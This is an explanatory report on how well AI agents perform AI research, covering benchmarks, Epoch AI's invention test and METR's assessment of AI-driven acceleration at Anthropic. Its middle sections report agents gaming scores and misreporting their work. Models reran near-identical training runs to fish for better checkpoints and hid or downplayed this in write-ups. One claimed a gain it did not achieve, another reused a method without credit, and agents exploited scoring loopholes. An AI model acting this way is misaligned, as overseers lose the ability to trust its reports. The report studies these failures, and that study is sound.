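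In other studies, models pick the better of two options. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) tested this with pairs of research ideas from published papers. Language models without special training did no better than chance, but GPT-4.1 reached 77% accuracy after fine-tuning on 6,000 older pairs. On 45 pairs from language research, the fine-tuned system got 29 right, compared with 22 for a majority vote of five experts and 27 for the best expert on each topic. The experts' scores suggest that people also find it hard to pick the better idea, although the sample is small. On unpublished ideas, the system's accuracy was 63.6%.

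Choosing the better of two complete programs for a Kaggle-style task is also hard for models without special training. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a best accuracy of 61.5%. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 5,000 of the same program pairs and reached 79.4%, or 71.5% when neither program had appeared in training, though all the tasks had. A predictor that beats chance can still do harm, since a selector with 56% accuracy lowered the final scores of all three agents that Lee and colleagues tested.

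Lee and colleagues argue that a model should predict which program wins, not how each run would unfold. Any prediction uses only the code and the task description, so imagining the run adds no evidence and can introduce errors. A predicted run can still be useful for debugging. *MLE-World* (Ko, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model on about 497,000 logged runs to predict a program's error messages, training logs and score. The model correctly predicted the output of 77.9% of new programs, compared with 41.1% for the best model without this training. Its score predictions were within 5% of the true value 78.1% of the time, but a simple rule based on the most common past result for each task managed 55.2%. When the model's confidence is low, the agent runs the program instead.

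A short experiment can make predictions more accurate. In *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026), leading models that saw only the code and earlier results picked the more promising of two programs 65% to 67% of the time. Accuracy rose to 78.5% when an agent could first run small trials for five minutes, and four hours of trials raised it only to 84.0%. In a research agent, five-minute trials closed about 70% of the gap between choosing candidates at random and always choosing the one with the best validation score.

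### Research judgement or knowledge of techniques

Lin and colleagues describe what the proposer learns as research judgement, which fits some of the results. The proposer learned to suggest a Muon-type optimizer in 78% of its proposals for OLMo-3, up from 7%, and to stop suggesting it for NanoChat. Both decisions were right on held-out tasks, where this type of optimizer improved 93% of the OLMo-3 proposals that used it but raised the loss on NanoChat by an average of 0.044 bits per byte.

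But Muon was a well-known technique, and most of the other options were familiar too. The team had compiled a library of possible changes to training recipes, with 40 entries for autoregressive models, which also defined what a proposer could change. According to one entry, lowering the final learning rate helps if the existing recipe ends above zero, and it had improved all 15 earlier OLMo-3 runs but only one of eight on Marin, whose recipe already ends at zero. A proposer could combine entries, choose new values and suggest new variants for the builder to program, but Lin and colleagues don't report how much of the gain came from new variants.

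The differences between families suggest that the proposer mainly learned which known techniques suit which recipe. NanoChat's recipe already included many techniques from the NanoGPT speedrun, and no system's best proposals for it improved the loss by more than about twice the variation between seeds. The largest gains came on Qwen3, where adding a Muon-type optimizer helped every time. Matching techniques to recipes is part of a researcher's job, and the result on the unseen family suggests that this skill can carry over to new families. The experiments do not test whether the proposer can think of a technique that nobody has tried.

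They also test only single proposals on small models. The held-out models had between 115 and 486 million parameters, and a gain at that size may disappear in a larger model. A full research project would also require the proposer to learn from its failures over many rounds and decide when to abandon a direction. Wang and colleagues simulated part of this with eight rounds of 16 new candidates, from which the predictor could choose three per round. Using records from the same research setting raised the best gain found by 15.8%, and using records from other settings raised it by 11.6%. The candidates came from a fixed pool, so the simulation tested how well a predictor chooses among ideas but not whether a model can keep producing good ones.

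## Tests of research that goes beyond improving a given score

In all the work described so far, people chose the score before the AI system started. Researchers also have to invent methods without knowing whether a better one exists, and some of their questions have answers that no program can score. Skill at raising a given score may not carry over to these tasks. *an apple picking model for ai r and d* quotes Karpathy as calling autoresearch's improvements real but not yet groundbreaking research, and his agents "cagey" on open-ended ideas.

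Three studies from the summer and autumn of 2026 go further than autoresearch. AI4AI-Bench gives agents a fixed score to improve but lets them rewrite the whole training algorithm. Epoch AI asked models to invent a new training method, and a group led from Princeton University gave agents research questions with no score.

### A fixed score and a free choice of method

In Chi and colleagues' benchmark, agents have four hours for each task. During that time they can check a quick approximate score as often as they like, but they never see the final score. The study tested three versions of GPT-5.6 (Sol, Terra and Luna), Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3. Running these models at different levels of reasoning effort gave 29 configurations, each of which attempted all ten tasks once.

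For a task measured by accuracy, an attempt that beats the original algorithm scores

$$S = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{a - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

where $a$ is the new model's accuracy and $a_0$ the accuracy with the original algorithm. Raising accuracy from 12.7% to 13.8%, for example, gives a score of only 0.11.

The best system, Opus 5, averaged 0.250, and its best configuration averaged 0.288. More than a third of that 0.288 came from the puzzle task, where several agents replaced RL with imitation learning. Without that task, the configuration's average is 0.209. Opus 5 solved all the puzzles at its three lower levels of reasoning effort but fewer than a quarter at the two highest. With one attempt per task, an agent's average depends heavily on whether it happens to find a trick like switching to imitation learning.

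The results on six of the tasks show where the agents did well:

| Task | Original algorithm | Best attempt | Attempts that beat the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging image classifiers (accuracy) | 68.6% | 70.1% | 28 of 29 |
| Removing weights (perplexity, lower is better) | 53.4 | 13.0 | 27 of 29 |
| RL on puzzles (share solved) | 17% | 100% | 17 of 29 |
| Training a reward model (benchmark score) | 74.9 | 77.1 | 8 of 29 |
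| Learning mathematics from a stronger model (accuracy) | 43.6% | 44.9% | 5 of 29 |
| Fine-tuning on programming (accuracy) | 12.7% | 13.8% | 2 of 29 |

Nearly every agent improved on the first two algorithms, which were simple and left out well-known steps. On the last two tasks, which resemble ordinary language model training, most attempts produced no improvement.

Just under half of the submissions (122) altered how the model learns, often in several ways at once. Of these, 87 changed the loss, 66 added a new source of supervision, and 21 changed the data. Almost all the submissions (96%) changed how long training ran or how often it saved the model.

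Some of the best submissions began by making experiments faster. The averaging task supplies 72 image classifiers and a program that takes the plain average of their weights. One agent loaded all 72 into GPU memory, which cut the time to test a combination from about 190 seconds to 0.38. It then compared five methods. The two best were adding classifiers one at a time, which is an established technique, and learning how much weight to give each. Both scored about 70.2% on the agent's own test, compared with 68.8% for the plain average. With a quick and reliable measurement, the agent ran a sensible comparison but found no method better than the established one.

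Chi and colleagues compare agents with the code that came with each repository, which may be far from the best human work. *When AI Designs AI* (2026) uses the best published human results instead. Without reference papers, Claude Code with an Opus model slightly beat those results in recognizing bird species and labelling emotions in text. It did worse on two tasks with network data and two forecasting tasks. On one forecasting task, its error was 0.505, compared with 0.375 for the best human method.

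### Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval requires a model to develop a method that is new to it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes the first results. Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a post-training technique that would beat a strong baseline. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI then compared the gains from their techniques with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human method that neither model had seen.

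*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) introduced SDPO to address a weakness of ordinary RL. When a model writes a faulty program, its reward is a single low number, even if the test also produced an error message that explains the fault. In SDPO, the same model rereads its attempt with the error message in its prompt, and training moves its original predictions towards the ones it makes with this extra information. This teaches the model which parts of the attempt to change. Unlike with GRPO, the model can learn even when every attempt in a group fails.

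Sol improved on the baseline, but Fable 5 did not, although it reported an improvement. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but its method also slowed training. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains that broke the task's rules, the figure fell to 15%. Even this gain seems to have come from copying methods Sol had already learned.

Both models had inflated their results by repeating almost identical training runs. Picking the best of several such runs can make even a useless method look good, and the models knew this. Fable 5 wrote that some of its reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them. Both write-ups also described their methods at length but barely acknowledged the earlier work behind them.

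By the time Epoch AI finished the study, OpenAI and Anthropic had released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reimplementing SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, but it had searched the starting code for the name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. These runs test whether a model can make a known idea work, not whether it can invent one. Neither model matched the original paper's result, and Fable 5 also fell short when Epoch AI gave it the paper's full text.

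InnovationEval has so far used only one human method, and Epoch AI picked one that had worked. Most research projects don't produce anything as good, so a fairer comparison would give several human teams the same task and the same 3,000 GPU-hours.

The results are still a reason not to judge how inventive a model is by its performance on scored tasks. Fable 5 did far better than Sol on the NanoGPT speedrun's optimizer track, where recombining known techniques was enough, but Sol did better on InnovationEval. The reversal could be partly due to chance, or to Anthropic's decision to limit Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

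### Two unpublished research questions

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) say they tested Claude Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5 because of that limit. They gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet published, so the agents could not find the answers online or remember them from training. The researchers who wrote each paper then graded the agent's paper on the same question, using the conference's review form. Kirgis and colleagues call this a *shadow evaluation*.

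One question was whether changes to a language model's weights can break its personality down into separate traits that people can measure and control. The other concerned models like TabPFN, which make predictions about a table of data from labelled examples in their input. The agent had to design an alarm that detects when such a model's accuracy drops on new data, without access to the correct answers. The alarm must not go off for harmless changes in the data, and it had to use features specific to this kind of model.

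Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, separate GPU credits, and full internet access. It could use other AI agents as assistants and get reviews of its drafts from several AI tools. People fixed a software bug, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked for a more readable final draft, but they gave no scientific help.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environments. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because of a missing system directory, an agent found and fixed the problem. Most of the twelve coauthors surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors.

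The original researchers nevertheless rejected both papers, giving the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the TabPFN paper 1. The coauthors' median estimate had been a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance.

The personality agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. It hand-picked five traits, such as formal and verbose, and trained the model on small sets of text typical of each. It measured success mainly by counting words from a list for each trait. The reviewer objected that this could be circular, because a model trained on such text would use those words anyway. The agent's own experiments showed that changing the weights worked no better than an existing technique that steers the model's internal activity as it runs. The reviewer did find it interesting that training a model on the style of harmful answers did not make it behave badly in general.

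The TabPFN agent tried six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that the model's internal signals offer no advantage for this purpose. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy, because a few failed attempts can't show that all others would fail. The agent also proposed an alarm based on the model's confidence, which the reviewer considered a copy of earlier work. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the alarm scored 0.76 on artificially altered data but only 0.60 on real data.

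Over fifteen rounds of self-review, an AI reviewer never accepted either paper, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, their reviews could serve as a reward for RL and extend training to questions that have no automatic score. Kirgis and colleagues can't tell whether the reviewer is that reliable, because both papers were bad and a reviewer that rejects everything would also have been right about them.

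The study also covers only two questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches, though their specific objections, such as the circular word count, don't depend on who wrote the papers. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report failure, which may have pushed one of them towards a negative result. Several members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They disclosed this and released reviews and logs so that others can check their interpretation.

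### Weak ideas, poor experiments and misread evidence

Both reviewers found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ones, so a lack of initial ideas does not explain the rejected papers. The agents had more trouble finding a second approach after the first failed. Earlier research fits this pattern. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), reviewers rated a language model's ideas as more novel than human researchers' ideas, but the advantage disappeared once experts carried out both sets.

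Agents rarely produce ideas that are both new and effective. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) examines 252 agent solutions to AI research tasks, each the best of three attempts. Only three (1.2%) went clearly beyond established approaches, while 16 (6.3%) exploited loopholes in the scoring. The novel solutions did not come mainly from the models with the highest scores, so a good average score is a poor guide to originality. These solutions approached a particular task in a new way but did not introduce new technical components.

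Poor experiments can make a good idea look bad. Suppose a new method raises accuracy from 80% to 82%, and an agent tests the old and new methods on separate sets of 100 examples. The standard error of the difference is about 5.5 percentage points, so the new method will look worse about 36% of the time. With 10,000 examples in each set, this would almost never happen. Kirgis and colleagues' agents rejected their most ambitious hypotheses after small tests, often on artificial or hand-picked data. Fable 5.1 likewise abandoned SDPO, a method known to work, although the agent may have implemented it incorrectly.

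The agents also drew the wrong conclusions from their results. The TabPFN agent treated a few failures as evidence that a whole class of methods could not work, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 presented chance variation as a gain. Having a score to raise may encourage the second error. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with Sol, it registered its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result. In Epoch AI's test, where it had a score to raise, Sol concealed its reruns. The two tests also differed in their instructions and software, so the score may not be the only cause.

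Predicting results accurately and understanding why they hold are also different skills. In *EurekaBench* (2026), agents run experiments and look for mechanisms that explain what they observe. The best agents predicted results about as accurately as human scientists but were much worse at drawing scientific insights from the mechanisms they found.

### How much the budgets mattered

More money probably would not have gotten the two rejected papers accepted. Both agents left more than half of their $3,000 unspent, and one declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another negative review. Sol, by contrast, spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out hypotheses, and had little left for larger experiments on the one it chose. Managing the same budget better might have helped, although the original researchers had worked for months and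 used far more GPU time.

Spending more did not reliably help in Chi and colleagues' benchmark either. A typical Opus 5 configuration cost $181 across the ten tasks, less than half as much as Sol's, and scored higher. But higher reasoning effort raised the average score from 0.094 at the lowest level to 0.196 at the highest, and led agents to run more tests and attempt changes to the learning algorithm more often. The effect of Epoch AI's limit is less clear, because nobody has published results for the same models with more than 3,000 GPU-hours.

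### Newer models and newer tests

All these studies tested models that developers replace every few months. Owen and Bye say that progress has been exceptionally fast and that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a large change between two generations of models. In a contest to train a small image classifier quickly, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 made mostly shallow changes, such as shortening the training schedule. Fable added new ideas to a stronger solution that the older models had been unable to improve, and it was also the best at exploiting the rules.

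In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that, in METR's tests of public models, abilities relevant to AI research were rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. The same month, Hong reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* on tests of six models using tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. Not all of those tasks are open-ended research, but the results show that the newest models can lead on benchmarks and still fall short in a real job.

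OpenRSI, a research community, is preparing tasks that allow much larger experiments, using up to about 20,000 H100-hours per run, roughly seven times Epoch AI's GPU allowance. These tasks will show what agents can do with more compute, but a fixed program still scores the results. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) instead gives agents open scientific problems and publishes the papers the agents write.

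Tests of invention are hard to repeat with newer models because each new model may have been trained on the paper that served as the human comparison. Using unpublished questions avoids this problem, but experts need days to grade the answers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5 on more papers, but OpenAI and Anthropic have already released successors to Sol and Fable 5.

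## Evidence from inside the AI companies

The tests described so far show what agents can do when working alone on assigned tasks. AI companies can also see whether the same models speed up their own researchers and whether new models improve faster as a result, but they keep most of this information secret. The most detailed public account is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, the nonprofit that ran agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. It thinks AI help with the research probably explains most of the speedup.

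### What METR measured

Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR to review its internal data and interview staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about 15 interviews. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on pre-training and RL, the compute used for each, staff numbers, and forecasts for a future model. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

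The main measurement that METR could publish uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the capability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. In its standard form, a model with capability $C$ gets the following score on a benchmark with difficulty $D$:

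$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

Here $a$ sets how steeply the score rises with capability. Because the method estimates difficulty separately, it can compare two models that were tested on different benchmarks.

To detect an acceleration, Anthropic's method is to fit one straight line to the scores before a certain date and another to the scores after it, then divide the second slope by the first. For example, if the best score used to rise by 10 points a year and now rises by 19, the ratio is 1.9. METR estimates a ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic's progress since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

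Including unreleased models changes the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, with no lasting change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised an earlier Anthropic estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

The figure also depends on METR's analytical choices. Other reasonable choices gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier results were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Considering all the evidence, including some it could not publish, METR settled on a factor of about 2 but would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

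Another problem is that Anthropic's models now score close to 100% on many of the benchmarks. With $a = 1$, a model whose capability is 3 units above a benchmark's difficulty scores 95%, and one that is 4 units above scores 98%. A few faulty questions could hide that difference, whereas the same gain in capability would raise a score of 50% to 73%.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this estimate very uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace has risen from 1 to 2, it would have risen only to about 1.2 without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, but thinks that factors other than AI probably contributed when it began in late 2025.

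Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview supports that last point. In a passage quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, the company attributed the gains it could identify to human research. It had interviewed the people who made the advances, and they had done so without much help from the weaker models available at the time.

The pace of AI progress has also nearly doubled before without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its public index began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models and more RL. METR's baseline period starts a month earlier, so the new acceleration is roughly in addition to that one. But the earlier case shows that a new training method can raise the pace this much by itself, so the timing of an acceleration is weak evidence that AI caused it.

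METR had better evidence than timing, including the interviews and the data on pre-training and RL. But *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version.

METR also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own. The speedup that METR attributes to AI therefore comes mainly from people working with it. Some researchers described "signs of life" that suggested AI could soon make such contributions without people. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding too.

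### What Anthropic redacted

METR controlled its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the text. METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing information. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers.

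The missing evidence includes key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be especially useful because they measure research output more directly than benchmark scores do. But full publication might not settle the matter. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's researchers were also unsure how to combine it.

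Bot Mutiny lists other limits on METR's independence. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR took no payment, but it acknowledges that criticizing redactions could affect its future access to companies.

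### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarizes it, Anthropic meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The acceleration must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more compute or other inputs.

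In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of 2. But according to Brinsa, a private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and Anthropic considered a factor above 2 plausible, although it thought the estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. METR calculated that one of the report's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

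Anthropic did not immediately comment on METR's assessment when Chan and Huamani asked. On 2 November, three days before METR published, it had said in a filing for its stock market listing that it might soon meet the threshold but had not found that any current model did, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. It based this on internal estimates and its expectations for future models, and it was still assessing the data. It also said it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight.

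Anthropic's statement is therefore partly a forecast, while METR estimated progress that had already happened. The statement doesn't confirm METR's factor of 2. Anthropic also has mixed incentives, since rapid progress appeals to investors but brings safety obligations under its own policy.

### Speeding up training code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes a test that the company runs on every new model. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to cut its running time as far as it can, and the faster version must pass the same tests of correctness as the original. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

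This is the same kind of task as the kernel benchmarks and the NanoGPT speedrun, and the size of the speedup depends mostly on how slow the starting code was. When METR gave agents a speedrun record that people had spent almost two years improving, Claude Opus 4.8 made it only about 1.5% faster. Anthropic warns that the 52-fold figure is not a real-world training speedup, and considers the comparisons between models and with a person more informative.

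The figure also measures how much faster the finished code runs, not how much faster Claude does research. If researchers spent 5% of their time on this kind of optimization, handing all of it to Claude would make them about 1.05 times as fast. Faster code would also let them run more experiments, but only where the original code was as inefficient as the code in the test.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.9% on its own self-improvement index. That is a large increase, but it does not mean that Sol can do 57.9% of OpenAI's research. In Epoch AI's test of inventing a training method, Sol achieved 15% of the gain from the human method.

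### Faster researchers and faster progress

Anthropic's other figures are easy to confuse with METR's because they are also multiples:

| What increased | Factor | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the small training program | about 52 | Starting code |
| Staff's informal estimates of their own speedup, late 2026 | about 12 | Working without AI |
| Code merged per engineer per day, second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2024 |
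| Staff's estimates of their own output, March 2026 | about 4 | Working without AI |
| Growth in AECI since October 2025 | 1.9 | March 2024 to October 2025 |

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, and that people now can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree.

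The staff estimates come from surveys and informal reports. The March 2026 estimate is the median answer of 130 employees, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had criticized an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and noted that people struggle to estimate such effects accurately. In that earlier survey, Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a no.

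A tenfold speedup of researchers is still compatible with a doubling of progress. Cotra treats a model's capability as the product of its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms, so their growth rates add. Suppose each contributes 1 unit of growth a year. To double the total from 2 to 4 with the same growth in compute, algorithms would have to contribute 3 units, three times as much as before. If algorithms had instead contributed two-thirds of the original growth, they would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speedup and AI's share of it.

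Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are equally important:

$$\text{algorithmic progress} \propto \sqrt{\text{labour} \times \text{experiment compute}}$$

With the same experiment compute, progress that is 2 to 3 times as fast requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about 10 because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. That is close to the staff's figure of 12, but the match depends on the assumption that labour and compute are equally important. If labour had twice the weight of compute in the formula, the factor before Cotra's adjustment would be about 3 to 5.

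### Well-specified tasks and research judgement

AECI is likely to rise before a model gets much better at open-ended research. Most of the evidence behind the index comes from tasks with clear answers, which are also the easiest tasks for developers to use in RL. If a company gets better at training on verifiable tasks, its index will rise faster even if its models are no better at choosing research problems. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain. The open-ended tests in the previous section are a reason to take that limit seriously.

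Anthropic has some evidence on less well-specified work. In one project, agents designed their own experiments on how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours and used about $18,000 of compute. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

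Another test comes closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken a detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the suggestion with the researcher's choice. It judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's better 64% of the time in April 2026.

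The researcher had made a poor choice at all of these moments, so a score above 50% does not mean that Claude has better judgement than the staff. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions won about 20% of the time. If good and poor choices were equally common, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would beat the researcher 42% of the time. Anthropic does not report how common each kind of choice is in ordinary work, but researchers presumably choose well more often than not, which would lower that figure.

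## How much of machine learning research these tasks cover

The table compares the cases described so far. It leaves out the evidence from inside the AI companies, which covers many kinds of work and has no common score.

| Case | Cost of one score | Noise | Cheating | Closeness to the real goal | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU kernels | Usually seconds on one GPU, after compiling | Low if the clock speed is fixed | Common: NVIDIA rejected 14.5% of its agents' kernels | Kernels up to 6.6× as fast alone made whole models at most 1.25× as fast | Reference program, test inputs, baseline |
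| Editing a training script | 5 minutes on one GPU | Low | Lucky seeds, fairly easy to detect | The changes cut a larger model's training time by 11% | Task, starting script, instructions |
| NanoGPT optimizer track | About 10 minutes on eight GPUs | Standard deviation of about 0.0013 in the loss | Repeating runs until one passes | Muon works in very large models, but evidence for the rest is weaker | Model, data, target, earlier records |
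| AlphaEvolve at Google | Up to about 100 hours of compute | Depends on the evaluator | Depends on the evaluator | Very close: Google uses the winning programs | Problem, evaluator, decision to deploy |
| Ideas tested by experiment | 25 minutes on eight GPUs | The best of 128 scores is partly luck | Leaking future tokens | Loss of one small model | Benchmark, starting code |
| Ideas scored by prediction | 3 or 4 cents | 61% to 69% of pairs ranked correctly | Proposals drift towards the predictor's mistakes | Estimate of a small model's loss | Tasks, real experiments, list of known techniques |
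| Inventing a training method | Up to 3,000 GPU-hours per attempt | Large enough to fake a gain | Reporting the best of many near-identical runs | Close, but tested against one human method | Goal, baseline, human method |
| Open research questions | Six days, up to $3,000 and an expert's review | One reviewer per paper | No score to cheat | Closest | The question |

People chose the goal in every case and the measure of success in all but the last. The cases differ most in how closely the score matches the goal. Scores that take little compute to produce usually come from a small model or an isolated piece of code. Google's matrix multiplication kernel is an exception, but it took up only about 5% of Gemini's training time.

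박정환 (2026), in *재귀적 자기 개선(RSI, Recursive Self-Improvement) 기법에 대한 서베이 연구 (2/2)*, summarizes a survey of 1,250 papers on self-improving AI, which similarly finds that the best-demonstrated improvements come from the most reliable scores. The survey describes this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. It ranks formal proof checkers as the most reliable source of scores, followed by tests and benchmarks, learned judges, and signals from the model itself.

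### The share of researchers' work

Nobody has measured how much of AI researchers' time goes to work that a program could score, and estimates vary widely. Owen asked eight researchers what would change if an AI system could add sparse attention to an existing model, fine-tune it and evaluate it. One said this would automate 60% of their time, and another said it would save "hours or days in a multi-month project". Six of the eight expected systems that could pass tests of this kind to automate a substantial share of their hours.

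Kwa assumes that coding takes up half of a researcher's time, roughly the median of what people tell him is reasonable. Coding only approximates verifiable work, because a program can score some work that isn't coding, such as tuning a training run, and some code is hard to score. One of Owen's interviewees pointed out that the hardest bugs produce wrong results without any error message.

A better estimate could come from Epoch AI's list of more than sixty research tasks, each rated from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI does the task with little or no human involvement). The ratings are Epoch AI's own judgements, and turning them into a share of the work would also require data on how long each task takes. Epoch AI made the list partly because forecasters tend to extrapolate whatever is easiest to measure.

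Even an accurate share of hours could mislead, because people change what they do when some tasks become faster. In early 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI, but the median estimates were that AI had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR thinks people take on extra tasks that AI makes quick but that matter less, such as building an interactive dashboard for their data. Both figures may be too high, since developers in an earlier METR study overestimated how much time AI saved them.

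Work can also pile up at the steps that AI speeds up least. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, combined a survey of more than 600 scientists with data on 15 million interactions with Gemini. The scientists reported saving nearly 7 hours a week, most of which they put back into research. They also reported having a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spending a lot of time checking AI output. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards physical experiments and validation.

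Most machine learning experiments need no laboratory, so a program can do more of the testing than in chemistry or biology. But as in those fields, speeding up the verifiable tasks would make the other tasks a larger share of the work. Suppose a researcher spends half of a 40-hour week on verifiable tasks. If AI makes those tasks ten times faster, they take 2 hours, and the other 20 hours make up 91% of the remaining 22.

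### The share of past progress

Another way to measure coverage is to ask which discoveries made AI training more efficient and whether quick tests could have found them. An earlier study had estimated that, between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace that reduction to particular changes.

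Researchers trained small Transformers, varied one component at a time and measured the compute needed to reach a fixed loss. Most of the changes, such as newer activation functions and ways of encoding word positions, each gave less than a twofold gain. The gains also overlapped. Together with the switch to the Transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, the changes made small-scale training 7.9 times as efficient, while multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7.

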